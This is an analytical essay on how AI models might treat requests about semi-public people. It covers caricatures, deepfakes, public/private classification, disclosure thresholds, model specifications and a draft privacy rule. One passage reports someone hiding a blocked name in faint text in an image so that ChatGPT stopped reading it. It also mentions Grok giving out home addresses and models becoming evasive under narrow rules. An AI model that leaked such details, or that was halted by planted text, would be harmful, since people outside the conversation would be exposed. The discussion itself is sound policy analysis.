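A buyer whose parcel never arrived uploads a still of the potter and asks for a caricature of him asleep on a mountain of unposted boxes. The model should draw it. The joke is about how he treats customers, which is part of his public role, and nobody will think he really sleeps on boxes. If he finds it unfair, he can reply to his audience of 300,000. The model shouldn't make the cartoon about his weight or his children, and it doesn't need his surname.

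The answer is less obvious if the user asks for a similar cartoon of the shopper as a dragon guarding the till. She did shout in a shop, and people may make fun of that, but the cartoon would add to a great deal of mockery of someone with no public role and no audience of her own. The model can draw the queue, the trolley and a dragon in her coat without copying her face from the clip. The joke would still work, and the picture would be less useful to anyone trying to recognise her in the street. Some developers would also allow the face, which is defensible for a mild cartoon.

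Another user uploads the clip and wants ten more seconds in which the shopper hits the other customer. The model should refuse, even if the user promises to label the video as satire, because labels get lost. It could offer the same scene with invented people in an invented shop, which would suit someone who trains shop staff or is making a film about rage in supermarkets. A user who insists on her face usually wants people to believe that it happened.

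The buyer comes back and asks the model to play the potter so he can practise a phone call about his refund. This is a good use of a model. It can play a busy craftsman who gets defensive about late parcels, based on the buyer's description and the shop's published refund policy. It should mention once that it is guessing how the real man would react. If the buyer asks the potter character whether he is short of money, the model should step out of character or dodge the question, because any answer would be an invented claim about a real person's finances, which the angry buyer might repeat.

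The buyer might then want to publish the character under the potter's name, with his photograph and a copy of his voice, so that other customers can shout at it. The rehearsal was private, and the buyer knew he was talking to a machine. Strangers who found the published version might think its excuses and promises came from the potter, and some would expect the refund it had offered. The model should decline to build it without the potter's consent, and could help the buyer write an honest review.

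## Classifying people as public or private

A model can treat the potter differently from the shopper only if it can tell that he has a public role and she doesn't. A human reader could work this out in a few minutes, but a model that answers millions of questions a day needs an automatic method, and these tend to rely on whatever is easiest to count. Meta, Wikipedia and Google have been classifying people on a large scale for years, and their rules show which signals are useful.

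### Rules already in use

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets its users be harsher about public figures than about private people. In 2020 it treated anyone with at least 100,000 followers on one account as a public figure. It also included people employed by news outlets to write or speak publicly, and anyone named in the title, subtitle or preview of five news items within two years. Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2020), a presentation to its policy forum, acknowledges that nobody had documented a reason for the 100,000 threshold and recommends raising it to 1 million. Meta's current policy, *Bullying and Harassment*, applies the term to state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over a million followers and people who receive "substantial news coverage".

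The potter's 300,000 followers fall below the new threshold, so it would have reclassified him from public to private even though his work had not changed. The county food-safety inspector can close a restaurant, but she counts as private because she works for a county and has no following. The shopper could count as public because newspapers wrote about her.

Meta does make some allowance for people like the shopper. Facebook's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) acknowledges that becoming a public figure "isn't always a choice". Meta now has a category of "limited scope" public figures, which covers people known mainly for activism or journalism and people who became famous involuntarily. If Meta put the shopper in this category, it would remove posts that compared her to vermin or ranked her looks. But because other people had made her notorious, she could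 not report posts that expressed contempt for her or attacked her character, as a private adult can.

She might never find out which category she was in. The 2020 presentation proposed that staff decide limited-scope status case by case, and NDTV reported that the company declined to share a list of its involuntary public figures, though publishing one would draw more attention to people who never wanted any. Some of Meta's protections apply regardless of category. It bans threats to release anyone's private address, phone number or medical records, however famous they are.

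Wikipedia's policy on living people comes closer to the idea of a public role. It advises against a separate article about someone when three conditions hold: reliable sources discuss the person only in connection with one event, the person otherwise keeps a low profile and will probably continue to, and either the event was not significant or the person's part in it was small or poorly documented. The man who shot President Reagan has an article because the event was significant and his part in it was central. The shopper meets all three conditions. The murder victim's sister does too, even if the murder was significant, because she only read out a statement.

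This rule works better than a follower count because editors have to consider what the person did. But it is slow, since editors usually argue over a proposed deletion for at least a week. They can also disagree about what makes an event significant.

Google's reviewers make a similar judgment when Europeans ask the company to remove results from searches for their names. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) analysed requests covering 3.2 million web addresses. People reviewed every request and made all the decisions. They considered whether the request was valid, who was asking, what the page said and who had published it. They labelled the requester a "private individual" unless a special category applied. An automatic system should copy this default so that missing evidence never leads it to classify someone as public.

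| Who asked | Share of web addresses | Share delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Private individual | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| Minor | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Public figure outside government | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Official or politician | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Company | 2.2% | 0% |
| Someone acting for a dead person | 0.4% | 24.3% |

Delisting requests from private individuals succeeded only about nine percentage points more often than those from public figures outside government. The type of information mattered much more. Reviewers delisted 96.8% of pages with personal information such as home addresses, and 92.6% of those with sensitive details such as medical conditions. They delisted 48.2% of pages about crimes, 20.7% of those with professional information and 3.4% of those about the requester's politics. The comparison is rough, since private people and public figures probably complained about different kinds of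 page, and the figures by type of information leave out requests that contained errors. Still, a system that focused on whether someone was public or private and ignored the type of information would be using the weaker predictor of whether reviewers delisted a page.

Newer figures point the same way on volume. By February 2025 people had asked Google to delist 6.8 million web addresses, and it had delisted 51.3% of those it had finished reviewing, according to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. Private individuals have made 90.7% of requests since 2016. (The 84.3% in the table is a share of web addresses, so the difference doesn't show that private people are asking more often.)

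Human reviewers can ask for evidence and check it. Bertram and colleagues describe a businessman convicted of benefit fraud who sent Google documents saying that a court had acquitted him, and Google delisted 150 pages. When he later asked it to delist pages about another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal, the reviewers restored all the pages they had delisted. From 2017 the median decision took six days, which is reasonable for a search engine but far too long for a chatbot.

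### An automated pipeline

An automatic system would have to do in a second or two what Google's reviewers do in days. It could divide the work into five steps.

| Step | Typical signals | What the signals measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the request concerns a real person | Names, job titles, descriptions, faces in an upload | Neither attention nor role |
| Settle which bearer of the name the user means | Other words in the request, search rankings, entries in databases such as Wikidata | Mostly attention |
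| Estimate the person's status | Followers, page views, number of news stories, a Wikipedia article, the model's own familiarity with the name; sometimes staff directories, company registers and election results | Mostly attention |
| Classify the information sought | Wording of the request, kind of record, link to the person's work | Sensitivity, and sometimes role |
| Decide | The results of the earlier steps, compared with a threshold | Whatever the earlier steps measured |

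Developers are likely to prefer signals of attention, such as follower counts, because they come in the same form for everyone and are easy to compare. Evidence of a person's role is scattered and takes some reading to understand. A council's staff page covers only that council's employees, and no database records that the public has a legitimate interest in a potter's refund policy but not in his surname.

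Suppose a user types the shopper's full name and asks where she works. The system detects a name. Several people share it, including a dentist, but nearly all the search results concern the clip, so the system picks the shopper even if the user means the dentist. It then finds 40 million views and dozens of articles, and labels her a public figure. It classifies her employer as ordinary biographical information, which is acceptable to give for a public figure, so it answers. Each step did roughly what its designer intended, but the answer helps a stranger find her at work.

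Errors also accumulate. If each of the first four steps is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all four are right in only about 81% of cases. A developer can avoid some of these errors by doing the fourth step earlier. If the user wants a private home address, the system can decline without working out which person with that name they mean or how famous that person is.

### How sure a model should be

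The last step has to turn uncertainty into a decision. Let *p* be the probability that disclosing a fact is appropriate, *C* the cost of a wrongful disclosure and *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal. If the model discloses, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it refuses, it is wrong with probability *p*, and its expected cost is *pR*. Disclosing is the cheaper choice when

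(1 − *p*)*C* < *pR*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *C* < *p*(*C* + *R*), so the model should disclose when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *R*)

If a wrongful disclosure is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the model should disclose only when it is more than 90% sure that doing so is appropriate. This threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so the developer doesn't need to put a monetary value on either.

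The harm a mistake causes depends on the type of information, so one ratio won't suit every type. The ratios below are invented, but their order should be uncontroversial.

| Fact | *C* compared with *R* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What software the engineer maintains | Equal | 0.5 |
| Which company dismissed the shopper | 9 times | 0.9 |
| The illness of the engineer's parent | 99 times | 0.99 |
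| The shopper's home address | 999 times | 0.999 |

With a single threshold of 0.9, a model that was 95% sure it should give out the shopper's address would do so, even though the expected loss would be 0.05 × 999*R*, or about 50*R*, compared with only 0.95*R* for refusing. The same threshold would make the model too cautious about harmless facts. If it were 80% sure it should tell a user what software the engineer maintains, it would refuse, even though the expected loss would be 0.8*R*, compared with 0.2*R* for answering.

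Google's delisting decisions are consistent with the harm varying by type of information. Its reviewers didn't use this formula, but they removed nearly every page with a home address and almost none about a requester's political activity. *R* also varies. A tenant who can't find out that a landlord keeps deposits may lose a month's rent, while someone curious about the potter's surname loses little.

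Every rule implies a ratio for how much worse it is to expose someone than to disappoint a user, whether or not its author has thought of one. Nobody can measure that ratio, so any figure is a guess, and a sceptic could say that the formula only makes guesswork look precise. But a developer whose model discloses medical details whenever it is 80% sure is already treating exposure as at most four times as bad as refusal, and should be willing to say so in public.

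A more serious problem is that a system may use the wrong probability for *p*. The formula defines *p* as the probability that this disclosure is appropriate, but a status classifier estimates the probability that someone is a public figure. That estimate is close to 1 for a senator, even when the user wants the senator's hospital records. The formula also assumes that the model can only disclose or refuse. It can often give a partial answer, such as saying that the shopper's employer dismissed her but not naming the employer, and this may do less harm than full disclosure or refusal.

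### Where the wrongful exposures come from

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, each for a fact that its developer allows it to give only about public figures. Of these, 7,000 are about public figures, 2,500 about plainly private people and 500 about semi-public people. The model discloses the fact whenever its classifier labels the person public. The classifier mistakenly labels 3% of the private people and 60% of the semi-public people as public.

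| Group | Requests | Labelled public | Wrongful exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 7,000 | 100% | 0 |
| Plainly private people | 2,500 | 3% | 75 |
| Semi-public people | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 375 |

The classifier is right about 96% of the time overall, but 80% of the wrongful exposures involve semi-public people, who account for only 5% of the requests.

These numbers are invented, but a high error rate for semi-public people is plausible because they have, by definition, the large footprint that the usual signals detect. In this example, halving the error rate for semi-public people would prevent more exposures than eliminating every mistake about plainly private people. The first change would leave 225 exposures, and the second would leave 300.

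The developer could end all 300 exposures by labelling every semi-public person private. But a model that applied this label to every kind of request would also refuse to tell the conference organiser about the engineer's software. A classifier that identified the subject on which someone is public would be harder to build but would make fewer of these mistakes.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

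The simplest way to protect particular people is to list their names, as OpenAI once did for images of public figures. In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT blocked certain names in text. When the name "David Mayer" came up, the chatbot produced an error message and ended the conversation. 404 Media found that two law professors' names, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect, and that asking ChatGPT to read "David Mayer" backwards didn't get around the block.

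Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before users saw it. The filter probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had said that he went to prison for bribery, when he was actually the whistleblower. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley had also complained publicly about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT had invented, although he said OpenAI never contacted him about it. OpenAI didn't explain the list to Ars Technica. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it soon lifted that block.

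The filter matched the name without checking which person the user meant. Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who changed their own name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings and found that ChatGPT then wouldn't acknowledge them.

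The block was also a poor remedy for the people it was presumably meant to help. It stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story about Hood, but also from saying that he was the whistleblower. OpenAI's interface for developers didn't have the filter, so products built on it could still have repeated the error. ChatGPT's visible failures also drew attention to the names. 404 Media counted five threads about "David Mayer" on a single conspiracy forum. If the murder victim's sister had asked for similar protection, strangers might have wondered what she was hiding.

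Outsiders could also misuse the filter. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. Anyone could have put a blocked name on a web page to keep ChatGPT from processing the page.

### Lists, classifiers and models that reason

Checking a request against a list of blocked names takes almost no computation, but it misses requests that describe a person without naming them and blocks requests about other people with the same name. The main strength of a list is that mistakes are easy to correct. OpenAI could let ChatGPT use the name "David Mayer" again by deleting one line. But people can appeal only if they know they are on the list, and users discovered ChatGPT's list by accident.

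A classifier trained on examples that people have labelled can recognise cases nobody listed. The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which asked 599 people to judge whether AI agents had shared too much in emails, messages and similar tasks, then trained three small models to predict these judgments. Training raised the models' accuracy on leaks from 44–49% to 77–82%. Two human annotators agreed about 78% of the time. A classifier can't do much better than this when people disagree, so any developer that promises 99% accuracy on privacy judgments has probably chosen easy cases.

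Small classifiers are cheap to run, and most of the expense is in the labelling. Their decisions are harder to appeal than inclusion on a list. If a classifier gives the engineer a score of 0.83 for being a public figure, he can say the score is wrong, but he has no reasoning to dispute. The developer can add his case to the training data but cannot be sure this will change the result.

The third option is to train the model itself to judge whether sharing information is appropriate in a given setting. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan et al., 2025) describes doing this with only about 700 synthetic examples. Each example gives the model a task and some personal information, some of which the task requires and some of which the model should not disclose. The model reasons about the situation, answers, and receives a reward equal to the share of required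 items it included minus the share of forbidden items it included. Over many attempts, it learns to give answers that receive higher rewards.

*It Takes Two* (2026) argues that a single reward number provides too little information for training, because it doesn't show which item lowered the reward. In its method, the model first explains why each item should or shouldn't appear. Two versions of the same model then act as teachers. One is given the reasons for sharing and the other the reasons for withholding, and the model in training learns to give answers that both teachers rate as likely. With one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that included everything needed and nothing forbidden rose from 23% to 43% with Lan and colleagues' method and to 53% with the two teachers. On PrivacyLens, a separate test of agents, leaks fell from 47% to 40% and 36%, respectively. The two-teacher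 method also needed about half the computing time per training step.

These are large improvements, but even with two teachers, the seven models tested got between 44% and 66% of answers completely right. Larger models do better without special training. In Tamber and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 leaked something in 23% of cases, and in 15% when its instructions stressed privacy. With those instructions, 71% of its answers leaked nothing and included everything the task needed. The test contains only situations in which earlier models had leaked, so leak rates in everyday use should be lower.

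Training can also produce a model that protects privacy by being unhelpful. When Tamber and colleagues used one of their classifiers to reward a small Nemotron model, its leaks fell from 56% to 28%, but it left out needed information in 62% of answers, up from 53%. Using a judge that was given human annotators' comments on similar answers instead reduced leaks to 29% and omissions slightly, to 51%. The comments presumably helped because they explained what the recipient needed as well as what was private.

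All of these experiments test assistants that handle a user's own emails, files and memories, not models that get questions from strangers about people like the engineer. The recipient and their reason for needing the information are clear when an assistant books a medical appointment, but often unclear when someone asks a model about the engineer. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi et al., 2025) found that filling in missing context made models' privacy decisions more accurate, by up to 22.3% on one measure. A model could ask the user for that context, but someone with bad intentions would lie.

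In theory, a reasoning model's answers are the easiest to appeal, because the model can state its reasons. The engineer could reply that a forum apology was never meant for recruiters, and a reviewer could check whether he was right. But a stated reason helps only if the model applies it consistently. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, quotes research in which GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as it went from one task to 40, and to 25.1% when it ran the same prompts five times, because it revealed different details on different runs. A person who successfully appealed one answer might find the same fact in the next.

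Further training can also erase what a model has learned about privacy without anyone noticing. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained six models on harmless office tasks in which the assistant used whatever information it could reach without asking permission. The models' accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by 70% on average. Models trained on the same tasks with an assistant that asked first lost less than 1.5%. Training on ordinary customer-support and empathetic conversations cut two models' accuracy by 17% to 24%, while their scores on a standard safety test changed by 2% at most. A company that adapts a model for its own help desk could therefore undo the developer's work on privacy and still pass its usual checks. This approach requires repeating privacy tests after every round of training.

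A developer can combine the three methods. A small classifier can check every answer for private home addresses, phone numbers and medical details, because the threshold for disclosing these is so high that the person's status hardly matters. A model that reasons about the setting can handle the rest, since only this method can distinguish the engineer's code, as part of his public role, from his knee. A list is still useful for reported errors, if each entry has enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name and blocks the false claim instead of the name.

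People also need a way to object to how they are classified. Google handled about 1.7 million requests in the first eleven years of its delisting process. It emails each requester its decision, with a short explanation if it refuses. AI developers could offer the same service. Many semi-public people could object without arguing that they are private in every respect. An engineer known for his software, for example, would only have to show that a particular fact has nothing to do with that software, which a reviewer could usually check in a few minutes.

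## Writing the rule for a model

If the engineer appeals an answer about his knee, the reviewer needs a written rule to judge it by. A *model specification* is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. OpenAI's, called the Model Spec, has a short privacy rule with examples, while Anthropic's, called a constitution, leaves most privacy questions to the model's judgment.

### OpenAI's privacy rule

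In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to withhold people's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". Under this rule, the fact that such details are already public does not justify sharing them. Whether information is private or sensitive depends partly on context. Public figures are a partial exception, since a model should be able to give information about them that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

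The rule has *root* authority, the highest of the Spec's five levels, so neither users nor companies that build products on the model can override it. An employer therefore can't get a fuller answer, even with a candidate's signed permission for a background check.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with three requests. One user asks for the phone number and email address of Toronto's mayor, and the model should give her office's details but not her personal mobile number. Another asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the model should provide a list with contact details, even though estate agents aren't usually public figures. A third asks for the home addresses, social security numbers and card details of everyone who works at a company called Acme. The model should decline to provide these and suggest another way to approach the company. In all three cases OpenAI counts a flat refusal as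 a violation.

A separate exception covers text that users supply. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for the names, class years and phone numbers in a spreadsheet, the model should make the spreadsheet. OpenAI reasons that reformatting adds little risk when the user already has the information. The exception doesn't extend to material that the user only links to, and the model may not fill in missing details.

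None of the people in these examples is semi-public, in the sense of being both widely known and private. The estate agents come closest to the potter, because they publish contact details to attract customers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) proposes testing a rule by whether one reader can answer a realistic prompt in a way that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. The privacy rule fails this test for the shopper's former employer. One reader could say that newspapers made her a public figure and printed the company's name, and another could say that the name is private because it identifies her. OpenAI also wants examples to address difficult conflicts, and the example of leaked card numbers doesn't do this.

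The rule is also less rigid than it looks. OpenAI allows no exception for historical or informational purposes once a fact counts as sensitive personal data, but whether it counts depends partly on context. The model therefore still has to use judgment to interpret the word "private", and outsiders can't easily see what it weighed.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the previous one and found that the explanation of why root-level rules exist now stresses "exposing private personal information" and puts less emphasis on physical harm. He thinks this is a change for the worse. Privacy already had root authority, so the change affects its prominence more than its force.

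A new passage on context may matter more. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, OpenAI now asks for "contextual integrity" by name. In its example, a user once told the model she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and should consider whether information is out of date, could be misread or was meant for a different audience. All three concerns apply to the engineer's forum post about his parent.

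But the pregnant woman is the model's user, while the engineer is not part of the conversation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the passage as intended to help models understand people's intentions and preferences. But KIberblick reports that it also covers tool results, which would include web searches, so a model could reasonably apply it to the forum post. It would be better if OpenAI added an example showing this. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases, and the older privacy examples have the same weakness.

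### What other developers publish

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, and try to explain the rules they do impose. Privacy is on a long, unranked list of values that Claude should weigh when a request might cause harm, along with access to information and creative work. The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. This exercise is useful for questions about the sister, because the model can't tell a curious reader from someone who means to turn up at her door.

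Anthropic's usage policy is more specific, but it is addressed to customers. It forbids them to collect private information, such as non-public contact details or health data, without permission. It's unclear whether this covers the engineer's bad knee, since he published that health data himself.

The other large developers also rely on terms for customers. Google prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models prohibits disclosing or inferring private information without a legal right to it. The ban on inferring is valuable because an agent can deduce an address that nobody has published. xAI's ban on violating people's privacy didn't stop Grok from giving out home addresses. Terms like these let a company close an account after someone has misused a model, but the potter can't learn from them how the model will respond to a stranger who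 asks for his surname.

### Fixed rules or judgment

The case for fixed rules is unusually strong for a few kinds of fact. Askell and Carlsmith say rules make the most sense when errors are very costly, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The shopper's home address meets all three conditions. Disclosing it could get her hurt. In tests, models' privacy decisions have varied from one run to the next. And without a firm rule, anyone who wants the address has a reason to invent a story.

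A model that judges each story on its merits also gives a liar more than one chance. Suppose it detects a false story 95% of the time. Someone who tries 20 different stories, each with an independent chance of success, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting the address. Under a fixed rule, the model's answer doesn't depend on how good the story is.

OpenAI adds that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its answer, so even a more intelligent model could lack the facts it needs to judge well. It also argues that intelligence can't settle which trade-offs are right. Both points apply especially here, because the person a mistake would harm isn't in the conversation to supply the missing facts.

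Rules do badly in situations that nobody foresaw. A viewer who sees the potter collapse during a live broadcast might ask for his address so that an ambulance can reach him. Under a fixed rule, the model would withhold the address and could only tell the viewer to contact the emergency services and the platform. That is probably the best advice anyway, but the rule leads to it by luck, because nobody wrote it with this case in mind.

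Askell and Carlsmith also worry that a narrow rule can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. A model trained to recommend professional help even when it doesn't serve the user might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model trained never to discuss private people might become evasive about anyone who isn't famous, and then refuse to help the sister with her letter to a newspaper. Explaining the purpose of a rule in training may reduce this risk.

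Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. The practical difference is smaller for privacy. OpenAI leaves the meaning of "private" to context. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic accepts firm rules where mistakes are severe. A sensible standard for semi-public people would set firm rules for the facts that are most dangerous to disclose and leave relevance to the model's judgment.

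### A draft rule

The following rule is for people with a large footprint and either no public role or a role limited to one matter.

1. **Subject.** Answer questions about the person's role or the matter that made them known, using facts that help explain it.
2. **Protected facts.** Withhold contact details, location (including workplace), family, health and any name the person has kept back, unless the person has offered that fact to the public in connection with the same matter.
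3. **Time.** Say less about the person as the matter recedes, unless they still have the role.
4. **Compilation.** Decide whether to combine facts separately from whether to give each one.
5. **Purpose.** Let a stated purpose widen the answer only if someone who lied about it could do little harm.

The subject clause turns the link test for newsworthy facts into an instruction. It limits what the model says but also requires it to answer, because silence can hurt people too, such as the Chinese woman whom a commenter wrongly identified. One objection is that the clause lets strangers set the subject, since they decided what the shopper is known for. But the model can tell users about the quarrel without identifying her.

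The protected facts usually have little to do with why a person is known, and their disclosure is hard to reverse, so the threshold for giving them out should be very high. They include a person's workplace, even though dozens of colleagues and customers may know it, because disclosing it can put the person in danger. In Remsburg v. Docusearch (2003), New Hampshire's highest court considered a case in which a man bought a woman's workplace address from an information broker and killed her as she left work. The judges doubted that a workplace people can observe is private, but they still held that a broker must take reasonable care when a sale creates a foreseeable risk of such harm.

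Without the exception in the same clause, the rule would absurdly stop a model from discussing details that people have made public themselves. Someone known for a video diary about her cancer treatment has chosen to talk publicly about her health, and the engineer named his employer in his conference biography. The clause also covers private information that the user hasn't asked for. OpenAI's wording covers requests for such information, but a model can also volunteer it, as Grok did with relatives' names.

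The passage of time is harder to write into a rule. A cut-off of, say, five years would be easy to test but would treat a murder trial and a quarrel in a queue alike. It would be better to remove the person's name first, then anything that would let a reader work it out, while the account of the event can stay indefinitely. The waiting period should start again if the shopper gives an interview about the clip, but not if a website marks its anniversary. Names matter to historians when the people shaped events. The shopper didn't, and historians can still find her name in newspaper archives.

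Compilation needs its own clause because a model can follow every other part of the rule and still produce a harmful profile. The test is whether one legitimate subject connects the facts. It should also apply to uploaded material, which departs from OpenAI's approach. The reasoning behind the alumni directory example is that the user already has the information, but a user who uploads fifteen years of the engineer's posts and asks for a timeline of his private life doesn't yet have the timeline. If someone uploads abusive messages from the engineer and wants them put in chronological order for the police, the model should help because the messages have a single subject, the abuse.

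Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new Model Spec adds an instruction not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, which would support this clause. A model that is not allowed to compile a profile therefore must not ask other agents to collect the pieces. The instruction is less helpful to a model that is itself one of those agents and sees only a single page.

### When the user gives a reason

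The purpose clause is the most likely to annoy honest users, so it needs the most careful defence. Suppose that 5% of the people who say they are the sister's old friends are lying, and that the harm a liar does by finding her is 100 times the benefit an honest friend gets from reaching her. If the model answers 100 of these requests, the honest users gain 95 units and the liars do 500 units of harm. The share of liars would also rise, because people would soon learn which claim worked.

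The model can give users the benefit of the doubt when lying would gain them little. If a user says they are preparing a lesson on online shaming, the model can give a much longer account of how the public reacted to the clip. That account hurts nobody even if the user isn't a teacher, so the developer doesn't need to know how many of these users are lying.

OpenAI uses similar reasoning about political persuasion. It warns that if a model tailored arguments to users who asked it to change their own minds, anyone could get round the ban by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. In its section on illicit behaviour, OpenAI also says that a model should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. That is good advice for privacy too, since a dishonest user can learn from the question what kind of answer to invent. A model may still ask what someone needs so that it can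 find another way to help. After declining to give the mayor's personal number, OpenAI's model offers to suggest official channels if the user explains why they want to get in touch.

A stated bad purpose should count for more than a stated good one, because people have little reason to lie in a way that makes them look worse. If a user says he wants to punish the shopper for what she did, the model should stop helping him learn about her, even if it would give the same facts to anyone else.

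### The four invented people

| Request | What the model gives | What it leaves out | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who has just seen the clip asks what the shopper did and whether she has apologised | An account of the quarrel, a note that the clip shows only forty seconds of it, and any public apology | Her name and employer | Subject |
| A buyer asks whether the potter's glazes are safe for food and where his studio is | What he has said about his glazes, any published test results, and the shop's contact details | The studio's location, unless he invites customers there | Protected facts |
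| A user who claims to be an old school friend asks how to reach the sister | Help with a letter that a mutual friend could pass on | Her contact details and where she lives or works | Purpose |
| A security researcher asks for everything the engineer has written about a flaw in his code | A full timeline with links | A remark about his parent's illness in one of the posts | Compilation |

The engineer's timeline could have dozens of entries and still be acceptable, because they all relate to the flaw. One of the links leads to the post that mentions the illness, so the researcher may see the remark anyway. Leaving out the link would make the timeline impossible to check, and a remark does less damage when someone comes across it in its original thread than when a model picks it out for them.

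The rule handles some cases badly. Suppose a local newspaper reported twelve years ago that a school had dismissed the potter for hitting pupils, and it printed his full name. He now advertises pottery classes for children, using only his first name. A mother asks the model whether her son would be safe with him. The dismissal is highly relevant to his public role as a teacher, and the time clause doesn't exclude it, because he is teaching again. But the model would have to connect his face or first name to the surname he has withheld in order to report it. The rule doesn't allow that even for her purpose, because any obsessive follower could claim to have a son.

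The model can tell her to ask the potter for his full name and whatever background check her country offers to people who employ teachers. An honest teacher would expect the question. If he refuses or lies, she may never learn what the model could have told her. An exception for risks to children would solve her problem, but it would give everyone else the most persuasive pretext, and the model might match him to the wrong man. The developer should keep the rule and admit that it will sometimes protect someone who doesn't deserve it.

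### People asking about themselves

A user who says "I am the engineer" is stating a purpose, so the same test applies. Most of what he is likely to want is harmless whoever he is. The model can summarise the engineer's talks, explain how to ask a website to remove a page, and work with anything the user pastes in, including his own medical history. It should not recite the engineer's address to prove it can find it, since the user might be someone else.

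If he wants a full profile of himself, he needs the separate service with an identity check. That service could follow European law, under which people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking.

### Children and the dead

OpenAI has special principles for users under 18, but a child whom an adult asks about needs a different kind of protection. A child can't be expected to foresee how fame will affect them, and often a parent chose it. If the potter's daughter appears in his videos, the model can acknowledge that she is in them but shouldn't discuss her further. A junior chess champion has something like a public role, so the model can give her results but not her school. When it is unclear whether someone is a minor, the model should assume they are.

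The protection should also continue into adulthood. A man whose tantrum at nine became a meme has no more reason to answer for it at thirty than he did as a child. Google's reviewers are already more willing to delist pages for minors than for other private people. Under the draft rule, if a magazine writer asked what became of William Sidis, the model would describe his childhood lectures but say very little about the rented room he lived in as an adult.

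The law mostly stops protecting people's privacy when they die. In most American states only a living person can sue over private facts, and the EU's main privacy law doesn't cover the dead, although member states may add their own rules. A model should broadly follow the same rule, because biography and history would be impossible otherwise. But living relatives still have privacy interests of their own. In National Archives v. Favish (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court let the government withhold photographs from the scene of a White House lawyer's death because his family had a privacy interest in them.

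A model can therefore discuss the murder victim's life and the evidence at the trial. It should leave out facts that mainly expose his sister, such as an inherited disease or the address of the family home, and it should not dwell on his injuries if the user only asked about the verdict. The time clause works in reverse here, because the model can say more as the people who knew him die and fewer of them can be hurt.

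### Declining without confirming

A refusal can give away the fact that it was meant to protect. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the shopper has a psychiatric diagnosis, and that the model would find any diagnosis she had. It always declines to discuss one it has found. When it finds nothing, it says so 80% of the time and declines the other 20%. If it declines, the user should now put the chance at

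0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

The refusal has more than tripled the user's suspicion. If the model declines every such question regardless of what it finds, the chance stays at 10%.

American government agencies use a version of this called the *Glomar response*, in which they neither confirm nor deny that requested records exist. It works only if the agency gives the same reply when there are no records.

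The model should therefore decide whether to answer based on the question, preferably before it searches. It can say that it doesn't discuss the health of private people, a rule that applies to everyone in her position. Saying that it can't share her diagnosis would confirm that she has one. It should respond to guesses the same way, without correcting wrong ones.

False accusations need an exception, because if the model will neither confirm nor deny that the shopper has a criminal conviction, the suspicion would remain. If she has publicly denied it, the model should report her denial. If the model has found no reliable source for the claim, it should also say so, and say that one commenter's word is not evidence of a crime.

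## Testing a model's behaviour

A developer that adopts the draft rule has to test whether its model follows it. The test needs a large set of prompts, because a model may withhold the shopper's employer from one user and give it to another who words the question differently. The developer has to decide what a correct answer to each prompt contains before seeing the model's answers.

### From a clause to a prompt

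Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* how OpenAI turned its Model Spec into a test. They picked out 225 clauses and, with help from AI models, wrote 596 short conversations, each testing one clause. Every conversation has a rubric, a note on what compliance means in that case. To check the rubrics, they wrote sample responses, had people label each one compliant or not, and looked for cases where the rubric led to a different verdict.

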